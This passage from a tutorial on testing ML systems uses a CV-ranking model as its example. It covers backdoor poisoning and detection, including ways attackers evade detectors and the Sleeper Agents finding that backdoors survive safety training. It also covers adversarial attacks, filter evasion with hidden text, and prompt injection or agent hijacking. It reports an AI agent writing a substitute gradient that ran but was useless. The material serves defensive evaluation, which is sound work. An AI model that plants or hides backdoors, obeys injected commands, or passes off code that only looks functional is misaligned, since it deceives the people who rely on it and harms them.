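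The figures in this table are invented, and show what the result might look like for certificates planted on invited CVs.

| Planted CVs | Attack success, average of five runs | Lowest and highest run | Success of a certificate never planted | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 2–4% | 3% | 88% |
| 10 | 4% | 2–7% | 3% | 88% |
| 25 | 10% | 3–31% | 3% | 88% |
| 50 | 38% | 12–71% | 3% | 88% |
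| 100 | 82% | 74–90% | 3% | 88% |
| 250 | 97% | 95–99% | 4% | 87% |

Clean accuracy barely changes at any of these doses, so the company's usual test would not reveal the attack. Attack success starts to rise between 10 and 25 planted CVs. At 25, the average is 10%, but in one run the certificate lifted 31% of weak CVs. The company should take that run seriously, because it trains only one model a year and can't know in advance whether it will get a lucky one. Such large differences between runs are realistic, since Hu and colleagues found them even when they repeated the same attack on models of the same size.

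If an agency could plausibly place 50 CVs in the archive, this training process is not safe enough. The engineers could tighten the cap on each agency or remove unfamiliar certificates from the training text, then run the experiment again. A successful change moves the curve to the right, which means the attack needs more CVs. The curve applies only to this kind of marker, and a different trigger, such as a writing style, could have a quite different curve.

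### Searching for a trigger nobody has told you about

For the detection test, the engineers have one finished model and no list of suspicious phrases. They can choose among four main methods, which differ in the access they need and the kind of trigger they can find.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it assumes about the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the trigger | The model's weights, usually some sample inputs, and a lot of computing time | It is short and fixed, and reliably changes the output |
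| Comparing internal activations | Access to the model's internal values, and often the training data or inputs with the trigger | Inputs that contain it produce unusual internal values |
| Examining the weights | The weights, and a collection of similar models known to be clean or poisoned | Planting it left a statistical trace like those in the collection |
| Comparing with a reference model | The weights of the suspect model and of a trusted earlier version, often with several clean fine-tuned models | The attacker planted it after the trusted version |

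The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that the American intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. NIST trained clean and poisoned models and kept some of them secret, and research teams submitted software to tell the clean models from the poisoned ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives most results as ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and random guessing scores 0.5.

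### Reconstructing the trigger

This method, also called trigger inversion, works backwards from the behaviour the attacker would want. In the ranking system that is easy to guess, since nobody would plant a certificate to get their own candidates rejected. PICCOLO, one of the TrojAI methods for text, could work on the ranking model roughly like this:

1. The engineers take CVs that the model rates poorly and add an empty slot to each.
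2. They fill the slot with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary. A mixture can change gradually, which a single word cannot.
3. They use gradients to adjust the weights of the words until the model begins to rate the CVs highly.
4. They take the words with the largest weights and check whether the model is unusually sensitive to them.

Across 3,839 models, about half of them poisoned, PICCOLO had a ROC-AUC of about 0.9. It does not need to recover the exact trigger phrase, which is useful because the engineers can investigate a certificate from part of its name. But an attacker who knows about the method can make it fail. GRASP, an attack built by one of the TrojAI teams, changes how the model responds near the trigger so that gradients no longer lead to it.

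A chatbot is harder to test because the attacker might want it to produce any sentence. BAIT, another TrojAI method, therefore searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. It tries each word fragment as the start of a reply and checks whether the model gives the rest an unusually high probability. According to Reese and colleagues, BAIT averaged 0.98 on a set of language models, while older methods averaged 0.61. BAIT would be a poor choice for a ranking model that outputs only a score, because there is no planted sentence to find.

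*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. As Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, the scanner prompts the model with the special tokens that normally mark the parts of a conversation, which can make it reproduce fragments of its training data. The scanner then picks out suspicious strings from these fragments and tests each one. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less random. Incomplete versions of the trigger often work too, which gives the scanner more than one chance to find it. The scanner needs the model's files but no gradients or extra training.

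*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is a good result, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%. The scanner was less reliable when the trigger made models write insecure code, which can take many forms. It may also struggle with the ranking system, because a backdoor can't much reduce the randomness of a model that only chooses between "invite" and "reject".

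Triggers based on meaning are even harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the planted behaviour and tried to work out such triggers from a model's internal values. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. If the agency's candidates all described leading a team through a crisis, each in their own words, a scanner would have no common string to recover.

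### Comparing internal activations

As a model processes a CV, it computes many intermediate values, called activations. In the job-application system, the engineers could run the new model on the applications of everyone recruiters invited, record the activations and look for a small group whose activations differ from the rest. Ten CVs with the agency's certificate might form such a group, because the model rates them highly for a different reason from the others. In *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues (2021) called this approach promising but noted that it worked in only some cases. They also doubted that software alone could separate corrupted data from unusual data, since that may take knowledge from outside the model. A recruiter would have to look at the group and decide whether it makes sense.

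The method suits the archive, which the company holds, but not the downloaded model, whose training data the company has never seen. To test that model, the engineers could use a probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise a backdoor from the model's activations as it runs. In one TrojAI experiment, the best probe for each backdoor had a median ROC-AUC of 0.993. The result depended heavily on how NIST had planted the backdoor. The average was 0.998 when the planted reply always came straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text.

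Those probes learned from inputs with the trigger, which a company searching for an unknown backdoor doesn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites an experiment in which probes that learned from general pairs of contrasting statements instead scored above 0.99. Researchers had deliberately trained the models in that experiment to behave well until a trigger appeared, and it is uncertain how well the result carries over to a CV-ranking model with a much subtler fault.

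### Examining the weights

Weight analysis examines a suspect model's weights without running the model. For each layer, the software calculates figures such as the average weight, the largest weight and measures of the layer's overall structure. A classifier trained on other models, some clean and some poisoned, then uses these figures to classify the suspect model as clean or poisoned. The method is quick, but its results in TrojAI varied widely. Its ROC-AUC was 0.99 in one round on malware detectors, 0.72 in a later one and 0.95 in a round on language tasks.

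This method works less well on large models because a backdoor can be spread across more parameters, in many small changes that don't stand out individually. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites detectors of this type whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

Few companies have the poisoned models needed to train such a classifier, but the resistance experiment would produce about sixty. These would all have the same architecture as the real model, so the engineers could keep them for this purpose. A classifier trained on them might recognise only invented certificates, so the engineers should also check it against a few models poisoned in a different way.

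### Comparing with a reference model

Engineers who trust the base model can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model and examine only what fine-tuning changed. Khilar used this difference to look for the trigger itself. The method measures how strongly the changed weights respond to each of the roughly 50,000 word fragments in the vocabulary. Because ordinary fine-tuning also strengthens the response to many fragments, it compares each result with the same measurement in several clean models fine-tuned from the same base. The fragment whose response most exceeds its level in the clean models is the best candidate.

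For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top candidate was part of the real trigger. An early version of the detector also flagged two of six clean models, which had been fine-tuned with different settings from the reference models. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the detector flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor.

Khilar then tested the method against an attacker who added the detector's own measurement to the training objective and penalised high values. The method no longer found the trigger, while the backdoor worked every time and clean accuracy did not change. The experiments also used a simple question-answering task and models with at most about half a billion parameters. For the company, the method is a reasonable check on what its own archive did to the model, because an agency that only sends in CVs cannot alter the training objective.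 It gives less assurance against a malicious publisher, who can alter that objective and could also have planted a backdoor in the model that the engineers use as their reference.

### False alarms and weak backdoors

A scanner that detects every backdoored model may still be of little use if it also flags every clean one. The scanner described in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labels each model "clean", "suspicious" or "backdoored". It labelled all three backdoored models "backdoored", but all five clean models "suspicious". Its false-alarm rate is therefore 0% if a company ignores the "suspicious" label and 100% if it acts on it.

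When few models are poisoned, most of a scanner's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose that one downloadable model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 88% of these and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. For every 1,000 models scanned, it raises about 50 false alarms and, on average, fewer than one correct alarm. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but on its own it is weak evidence of an attack.

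Tests can raise an alarm on a model that nobody poisoned, because clean models can learn shortcuts that behave like backdoors. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans. For example, the ranking model might promote any CV that mentions a famous university, even if the applicant only attended a weekend course there. Applicants could exploit this without poisoning anything, so the company needs to fix the shortcut even if nobody planted it.

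The best TrojAI scores also came from detecting strong backdoors. In the round on large language models, NIST included a poisoned model only if each trigger worked more than 95% of the time, and the four best teams all scored 1.00. When testers later gave the same detectors 12 models with weaker triggers, the results varied widely, and one detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors made only a small difference to detection. A recruitment agency selling a certificate that acts as a trigger would profit from a weak backdoor even if the certificate helped only one candidate in three.

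### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors will not fully solve the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for certain kinds of model, someone who controls the training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even if the tester can read every weight. "Efficient" here means roughly that the test finishes in a practical amount of time as models grow.

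As Khilar summarises it, the proof covers two types of small, two-layer network and depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve, much as encryption does. Later work extended similar results to larger image models. The attacker also has to construct the weights directly. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that an attacker who can only poison the data is in a weaker position, because a tester with the weights can reconstruct any backdoor that ordinary training can learn.

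The theorem therefore gives the job-application company more reason to worry about the downloaded model than about the archive. It means that no scan can certify a model from an untrusted publisher as clean, so the file's origin matters however good scanners become. The theorem doesn't prove that undetectable backdoors exist in today's language models.

### What to do after a positive or doubtful result

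The engineers first test the finding by adding the suspected phrase to a few hundred weak CVs, adding similar but unrelated phrases to copies of the same CVs, and comparing the rankings. If the suspected phrase affects the rankings no more than the other phrases do, the alarm was probably false, or the scanner found only part of the trigger.

If the effect is real, they need to find out where it came from. Searching the archive and its provenance records may show the source immediately. Otherwise, they can train two more models. The first starts from the same base model but leaves out every record that contains the phrase. The second keeps those records but starts from a different publisher's base model. If the phrase works only in the first model, the backdoor came from the downloaded base model, and if it works only in the second, the backdoor came from the archive.

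Deleting the planted records and retraining deals with poison in the archive, but not with a poisoned base model, because the company can't delete data that somebody else used to train it. The company can instead try to repair the base model or reject it.

Evidence suggests that backdoors in language models can be hard to remove. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study summarised by Reese and colleagues, examined models that wrote safe code until the prompt suggested that the year was 2024. The backdoor survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the problem from later tests. Backdoors lasted longest in the largest models. Some experiments on poisoned training text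 found that backdoors faded with further training, but the company cannot know in advance whether a backdoor in its model will fade.

TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (accuracy after repair ÷ accuracy before)

Suppose a repair cuts attack success from 95% to 10% and accuracy drops from 88% to 84%. The fidelity is (85 ÷ 95) × (84 ÷ 88), or about 0.85. After this repair, one in ten candidates who buy the certificate would still benefit. On image classifiers, the best TrojAI repairs scored at least 0.94. In the published results for large language models, the best score was 0.52, even though any model that was clean to begin with received full marks for attack removal.

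Repair works better when engineers know the trigger. In experiments on smaller language models, a TrojAI team used reconstructed triggers to train the backdoor away, and attack success fell from 98.7% to 5.8%. But the weights that contain traces of a trigger are not necessarily the ones that make the backdoor work. When Khilar reset every weight that the detector had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

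Because so many free models are available, the company should reject a poisoned base model and start again from another publisher's. Repair makes more sense for an organisation that spent millions on training and has no substitute. If a scan gives a doubtful result, the engineers should run a second one with a method that relies on different assumptions, for example by following trigger reconstruction with a comparison against a reference model. If the doubt remains, they can decide based on how much work the fix would take. Removing forty questionable CVs and retraining takes an afternoon, so they can do it without first proving an attack.

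Whichever remedy they choose, they should test the new model with the old trigger and with fragments of it. Microsoft found that a single fragment of the original phrase could set off the backdoor in some models, so half of the certificate's name may still set it off in a repaired model even if the full name does not.

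## Testing a model against altered inputs

A model that passes every poisoning test can still make errors when someone alters its input. Researchers developed most tests for altered inputs on image classifiers, but the same logic applies to CVs.

### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy, or clean accuracy, is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when each input may be altered within stated limits. With S as the set of permitted changes and err(x, δ) again equal to 1 when the model gets input x wrong after change δ,

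robust accuracy = 1 − (1/n) · Σ ( maximum of err(xᵢ, δ) over every δ in S )

In robust accuracy, an input counts as wrong if any permitted change to it makes the model err. A score of 70% means little without S, the set of permitted changes, because a weak model tested on tiny changes could score the same as a strong model tested on large ones.

With images, S usually limits how far each colour value can move. These values run from 0 to 255, and a common limit is 8 in either direction, which researchers write as 8/255. They call this an ℓ∞ limit because it restricts the largest single change. An ℓ2 limit restricts the overall distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few values a lot or many values slightly.

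Testers can rarely calculate robust accuracy exactly, because there are too many permitted changes to try. An attack can miss a change that works, so attack results give an upper limit. A mathematical proof gives a lower limit:

share proved safe ≤ robust accuracy ≤ share that survives the attacks

If a model gets 300 of 1,000 images wrong under attack, and the testers can prove that it classifies another 450 correctly under every alteration the test allows, its robust accuracy is between 45% and 70%.

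### How small changes add up

A model that adds up weighted features shows why tiny changes can matter:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Let an attacker move each feature by at most e. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker reduces every feature with a positive weight by e and raises every feature with a negative weight by e. The score falls by

e · ( |w₁| + |w₂| + … )

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and e = 0.1, the fall is 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.1. With 1,000 weights of 0.01 and the same e, each feature contributes only 0.001, but the total fall is 1.0. The second model's weights are 20 to 50 times smaller, yet its fall is ten times as large. Even a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values that an attacker can change.

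Random noise is far less harmful. If each of the 1,000 features moves by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.03 (the square root of 1,000, times 0.001). A model can therefore look very stable in a noise test and still fail when someone chooses the direction of every change.

### The standard attacks

Neural networks are not linear, but over short distances many behave almost as if they were. The **one-step gradient method** uses this. It calculates the gradient once, then moves every value by the full permitted amount in the direction that increases the loss:

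x′ = x + e · sign( gradient of the loss at x )

This finds the worst change exactly for the linear model above, but a network's gradient changes along the way, so one large step can end at an input that causes no error.

**Projected gradient descent**, or PGD, takes many small steps instead. As Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, it works as follows:

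1. Start from a random point within the permitted limits.
2. Calculate the gradient there and take a small step that increases the loss.
3. If the step goes outside the limits, move back to the nearest permitted point. For example, if a colour value started at 100 and may move by 8, a step to 110 becomes 108.
4. Repeat, often hundreds or thousands of times.

A related family of attacks searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The size of that change shows how close the model is to an error on each input, which a single pass-or-fail result at 8/255 does not.

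Query-only attacks are black-box methods that use the model's scores or just its final answers. Testers with full access to the model should run them too, because Tramèr and colleagues found that these attacks sometimes succeed where gradients are hard to use.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so a tester cannot weaken the test by choosing poor settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four as two versions of PGD that use different measures of error, an attack called FAB, and the query-only Square Attack. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

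*RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a short demonstration of how a model's score falls as attacks improve. It uses 50 images and a model trained to resist changes of up to 8/255. The model got 92% right without an attack and 58% under ordinary PGD. One AutoAttack component reduced this to 54%, and a second reduced it to 52%. On the full test set, the same model scores 59.53% under the whole of AutoAttack. Since the full attack is stronger, the higher figure must come from the choice of images. With only 50 images, the result has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

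### When a good result is false

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is not working, and both produce a high score. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe five signs of a broken attack:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than repeated steps. The repeated attack has probably become stuck.
- Query-only attacks beat gradient attacks.
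- The attack does not reach 100% success when there is no limit on the change. An attacker who can replace the whole picture should always win.
- Random sampling finds successful changes that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger permitted change does not make the attack more successful.

A test may still be unsound when none of the five signs appears. Testers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient check, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it does not cover every case.

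Mistakes in the test software can also produce a good score. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found that many robustness tests use unverified attack code or give different attacks different amounts of computing time. They built a benchmark that ranks implementations of the same kind of attack under equal conditions.

Building the attack in stages makes such faults easier to find. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages: run the defended model correctly, obtain gradients through all of it, check that one attack step does some damage, and then repeat the step. The third stage can reveal a useless gradient even when the code runs. In one experiment, an AI agent couldn't calculate the gradient of a defence, so it wrote a substitute that ran but just added up the input pixels, which gave a gradient that was useless for finding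 an attack.

### Defences that later attacks broke

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which made the gradient useless to an attacker without making the model much more robust. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, and reduced accuracy to 0% for four.

The attacks targeted three ways of hiding a gradient. Some defences included a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding every colour value. The attacker ran this step normally but treated it as changing nothing when calculating the gradient. Other defences altered the input at random, so the attacker averaged the gradient over many random draws. The third group passed the input through so many rounds of calculation that the gradient became extremely small or extremely large. The attacker rewrote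 the problem so that the gradient no longer had to pass through every round.

Researchers then began testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of the defence, but this helped less than expected. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they attacked, nearly all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks. Many researchers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence.

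The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' inventors had tried. Some defences combined many parts, but only one or two of those parts gave any protection, so attacking them was enough. In other cases the inventors had set the wrong goal for their test attack, and even a perfect search would not have produced a misclassified image.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Newer defences have continued the same pattern. Diffusion purification adds noise to each incoming image, then removes the noise with a generative model trained to do so, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too. The original test, on the small images of the CIFAR-10 data set, gave a robust accuracy of 70.64%. Two later teams measured about 46%, and a third measured 16.8%, according to Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*.

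Much of this disagreement is about how to treat randomness. Yuezhang and Wei measured robust accuracy of 71.9% under ordinary PGD when the defence drew fresh random numbers each time, and 59.3% when the attack averaged over many draws. Accuracy fell to 23.7% when they fixed the random numbers so that the attacker faced exactly the version used in the test.

Researchers still dispute which of these figures to report. The lowest is too pessimistic if the attacker cannot predict the random numbers. But a company may fix those numbers to make its decisions reproducible, as the 2019 guidelines encourage, and an attacker who learned them would have an easier target. The threat model should state whether an attacker could learn them.

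Other tests used different kinds of alteration. *TARO* (2026) applied smooth, gradual changes that were not bound by the usual limit on each pixel, and two standard purification methods fell to 0.0%. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark of 16 defended models, nine types of attack and 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst combination, the models did worse than random guessing.

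*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) is the closest parallel to the job-application company. It tested AI agents that read pages from a web shop and had simple defences against altered content. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. The test covered only 60 cases, but the uncertainty ranges do not overlap. An applicant who learns which filter the company uses has the same advantage as the second attacker.

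AutoAttack alone does not solve these problems. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based defences because it could not get useful gradients through them. The problems also extend beyond images. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences for language models.

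Adaptive attacks now seem at least partly automatable, although Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that they could not be automated. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a group of AI agents broke 37% of real-world defences and 87% of simplified ones written as homework exercises. The agents used models from 2025, so current ones can probably break more. Both the company's adaptive tests and attackers' adaptive attacks therefore need less expert time than they used to.

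### Adversarial training and its price

Of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, the most robust was adversarial training. The engineers build the attack into the training objective:

choose θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of [ maximum of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) over every δ in S ]

In adversarial training, developers run projected gradient descent (PGD) on each batch of training images, then adjust the model to classify the altered versions correctly. With ten attack steps per batch, this takes roughly eleven times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training.

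Croce and colleagues publish results for many such models. The table gives the best robust accuracy for each of three limits, with an ordinary model for comparison. CIFAR-10 contains thumbnails in ten categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000.

| Images | Permitted change | Most robust model: clean accuracy | Most robust model: robust accuracy | Ordinary model: clean accuracy | Ordinary model: robust accuracy |
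|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Each value by up to 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Overall (ℓ2) distance up to 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | Each value by up to 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 76.52% | 0.00% |

The newest entries date from 2024. After a decade of research on a very simple task, even the best model on thumbnails misclassifies about a quarter of them under attack. These figures may still fall, because RobustBench accepts better attacks from outsiders and aims to show the best known robust accuracy for each model. It excludes defences that use randomness or whose gradients are zero, since these often only make attacks harder to run.

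Robust models are usually less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of similar design. In two rows of the table, the most robust model is more accurate, but it is also larger than the ordinary one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models' accuracy on unaltered images was lower by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, 8.5 on ImageNet, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. The CIFAR-100 gap was 14.0 points when Bunzel counted only exact matches. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point.

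A CV-ranking model would not necessarily lose the same amount of accuracy, but the thumbnail figure illustrates the stakes. With 5,000 applications a year, a loss of 7.6 points would mean 380 extra mistakes. If 1% of applicants hide text in their CVs, as Zhang and colleagues' counts suggest, adversarial training could prevent at most about 50 mistakes. A fix that sacrifices less accuracy, such as discarding invisible text before it reaches the model, would clearly be better.

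Adversarial training protects mainly against the changes used in training. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model got 74.4% right, while the three trained to resist small pixel changes got between 22.0% and 38.8%. However, adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption.

### Proving that no change can succeed

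A certified bound is a proof that no successful change exists, which replaces the search for one. One way to obtain it is bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each part of a network could take.

Consider a tiny network with two features, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, each of which may move by 0.1. It computes

h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = x₁ − x₂, or 0 if that is negative

score = h₁ − h₂

and invites the applicant if the score is above 0.45. Across all permitted changes, h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. The score is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which is too low to guarantee an invitation.

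The true minimum is 0.6. The calculated minimum was too low because it combined the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which no single input produces. A solver can tighten the bound by splitting the problem into x₁ below 0.6 and x₁ above 0.6. Each half then gives a lower bound of 0.5, which proves the invitation safe. On a real network, a solver keeps splitting until it has proved every piece safe, found a change that works or run out of time. The number of pieces can double with each round of splitting, so the method quickly becomes impractical for large networks.

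The 2023 international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers the use of such formal methods to assess neural networks. Research teams compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, where each tool has a fixed time to prove or refute statements about a set of networks. α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with splitting, won every year from 2021 to 2024. The competition networks are far smaller than a modern language model, so the company can't expect to run these tools on its whole ranking system.

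### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with larger models because it needs only their answers. The tester adds random noise to an input many times and takes the answer that the model gives most often. A small change to the input only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so the share of copies that receive each answer cannot change much.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 exactly how far the input can move before the winning answer could change. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the safe ℓ2 distance is

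R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

where p₁ is the probability of the most common answer and p₂ that of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01:

R = 0.25 · ( 2.326 − (−2.326) ) ≈ 1.16

Testers have to estimate these probabilities from a sample, which limits the radius they can establish. If 1,000 noisy copies all produce the same answer, a tester can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 0.993. This supports a radius of at most about 1.23, however robust the model is. Adding more noise increases the radius if the votes stay the same, but it also makes the input harder to recognise, so the votes usually become more divided.

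### What a certificate leaves out

The radius of 1.16 is an ℓ2 distance measured across the whole image, while 8/255, or about 0.03, is the change to each value. Changing all 3,072 values in a thumbnail by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, which is outside the certified radius. A certificate at 1.16 therefore doesn't show that a model would withstand the changes in the first row of the table.

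The proof also shows only that the model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the model confidently gives a wrong answer, the tester can still certify that no small change will alter it. The Shadow Attack, described in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), exploits this by making changes that exceed the certified limit but are hard to see. The model then gives a wrong answer for the altered picture, and that answer is stable enough to receive its own certificate.

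With smoothing, the guarantee applies to the combined vote from running the model on many noisy copies of an input, not to a single ordinary run. To rely on the guarantee, the company would have to make every decision by that vote. A proof about the model also does not cover the text extractor or the rest of the system.

*Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, and notes that an attacker only needs to find one undefended route. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) similarly concludes that no current defence combines practical protection, proof and the ability to work at scale for systems that handle both text and images.

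### Which changes to text should count

An attack on an image can change each pixel value by a small amount, such as 8/255 (about 3%), but words can't be changed by a fraction. An applicant can replace "led" with "managed", but a gradient step can't produce a word halfway between them. Text also has no obvious equivalent of the 8/255 limit, because changing one word out of 400 may leave a CV's meaning intact or may turn "passed" into "failed".

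The engineers therefore have to argue for the permitted set. A change belongs in it if a recruiter who saw both versions would give the same answer, because only then is a different ranking a mistake by the system. Three kinds of change are worth considering:

- **Synonyms.** A dictionary will suggest too many. "Assisted with" is a weaker claim than "led", so recruiters should check each substitution in the context of real CVs.
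- **Padding.** Invisible skills clearly qualify. Repeating a visible skill ten times probably does too. A false skill in plain sight does not, because it would mislead a recruiter as well, and checking it is a job for the interview.
- **Formatting.** Columns, fonts and file types should not affect the ranking, but they can change the order of the extracted text.

There can be too many combinations to test. In a 400-word CV where every word has four acceptable synonyms, there are about 85 trillion ways to replace five words. At 1,000 model runs a second, testing them all would take about 2,700 years.

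A greedy search needs far fewer runs. The software deletes each word in turn to find which affect the score most, which takes 400 runs. It then tries four synonyms for each of the five most influential words and keeps the best, which takes another 20. This search can miss substitutions that work only in combination, so it gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, as attacks on images do.

A language model converts each word fragment into a list of numbers, and the gradient with respect to those numbers can still suggest which replacements would raise the score. The software then has to try those replacements as real words.

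Robustness is sometimes easier to prove for text than for images. If the company supports 12 layouts and three file types, each CV has only 36 versions, and the engineers can test them all. If the decision is the same for every version, they have proved, without any special mathematics, that these changes don't affect the decision for that CV. Engineers can also remove a difference before the text reaches the model. If the extractor replaces "led", "managed" and "headed" with the same word, swapping them cannot affect the score. However, the model can then no longer distinguish them, even when the difference matters.

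### A test for CVs

For the ranking system, the engineers can test whether an applicant could get an undeserved interview:

1. **Choose the CVs.** They take 450 recent applications that recruiters rejected and that played no part in training. Applicants want to move up, so these are the cases an attacker would exploit.
2. **Fix the comparison.** They place each CV in the same list of other candidates and record whether it reaches the range that gets interviews.
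3. **Write down the permitted changes** before looking at any results, including the maximum number of synonyms and added words.
4. **Run the attacks on complete files.** Testing only the extracted text would miss faults in the extractor.
5. **Check the successful changes.** Recruiters read the altered CVs without knowing which ones succeeded. If they would now invite the applicant, the engineers remove that change from the set and search again.
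6. **Look for a false pass.** The greedy search should beat random changes, and the success rate should rise with the number of permitted words.

In this invented example, the system correctly keeps 400 of the 450 unaltered CVs out of the interview range.

| Permitted change | CVs wrongly lifted into the interview range | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89% |
| Up to five synonyms | 36 | 81% |
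| Any supported layout or file type | 12 | 86% |
| Up to forty invisible skills | 140 | 58% |
| The most effective of the three for each CV | 160 | 53% |
| All three together | 190 | 47% |

Only the last row describes an applicant who can use every trick at once. If a report gave only the first four rows, readers would think the worst case was 58%.

The table also shows what to fix first. If the extractor discards invisible text, most of those 140 cases should disappear. The engineers then need to test the filter with an adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows how it works. If the filter removes white letters, the attacker can try very pale grey ones, one-point type, or words placed behind a photograph or beyond the edge of the page.

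Invisible text that gives the model a command needs separate tests, because its effect depends on whether the model follows the command. The engineers should also run the formatting changes on strong CVs, because someone with a good CV in an unusual two-column layout could lose an interview by accident.

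## Testing systems that may obey instructions hidden in data

Forty invisible skills mislead the ranking model about a candidate, but the model is still doing the task the company gave it. A hidden command can change the task. This is possible because a language model receives everything as one stream of text:

output = f( company's instructions + job description + CV )

The plus signs just join the texts end to end. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give the company's instructions priority. But the model has learned this priority only from examples, so an applicant may find wording for which it fails.

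*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 study by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's NIST, describes this as the latest form of an old security problem. Databases used to have the same weakness. A customer could type a command into a name field, and the database would run it. Programmers fixed that by sending the command and the name separately, but current language models receive the CV through the same channel as their instructions.

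Planted text can do more harm if the model can act. The company's ranking model can only rank, but suppose the company plans to add an assistant that reads applications, answers applicants' emails and books interviews. This assistant would be an agent, and security researchers call it *agent hijacking* when planted text makes an agent carry out an attacker's task. Most of the evidence on prompt injection comes from agents.

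### Measuring outcomes instead of changes

Robust accuracy requires a limit on how much an input may differ from the original, but an applicant who writes a command has no original to stay close to. If the engineers allowed only five changed words, the test would exclude most commands.

Testers therefore fix the outcome instead. They write down what must never happen, let the attacker put any text in the places an outsider controls, and count:

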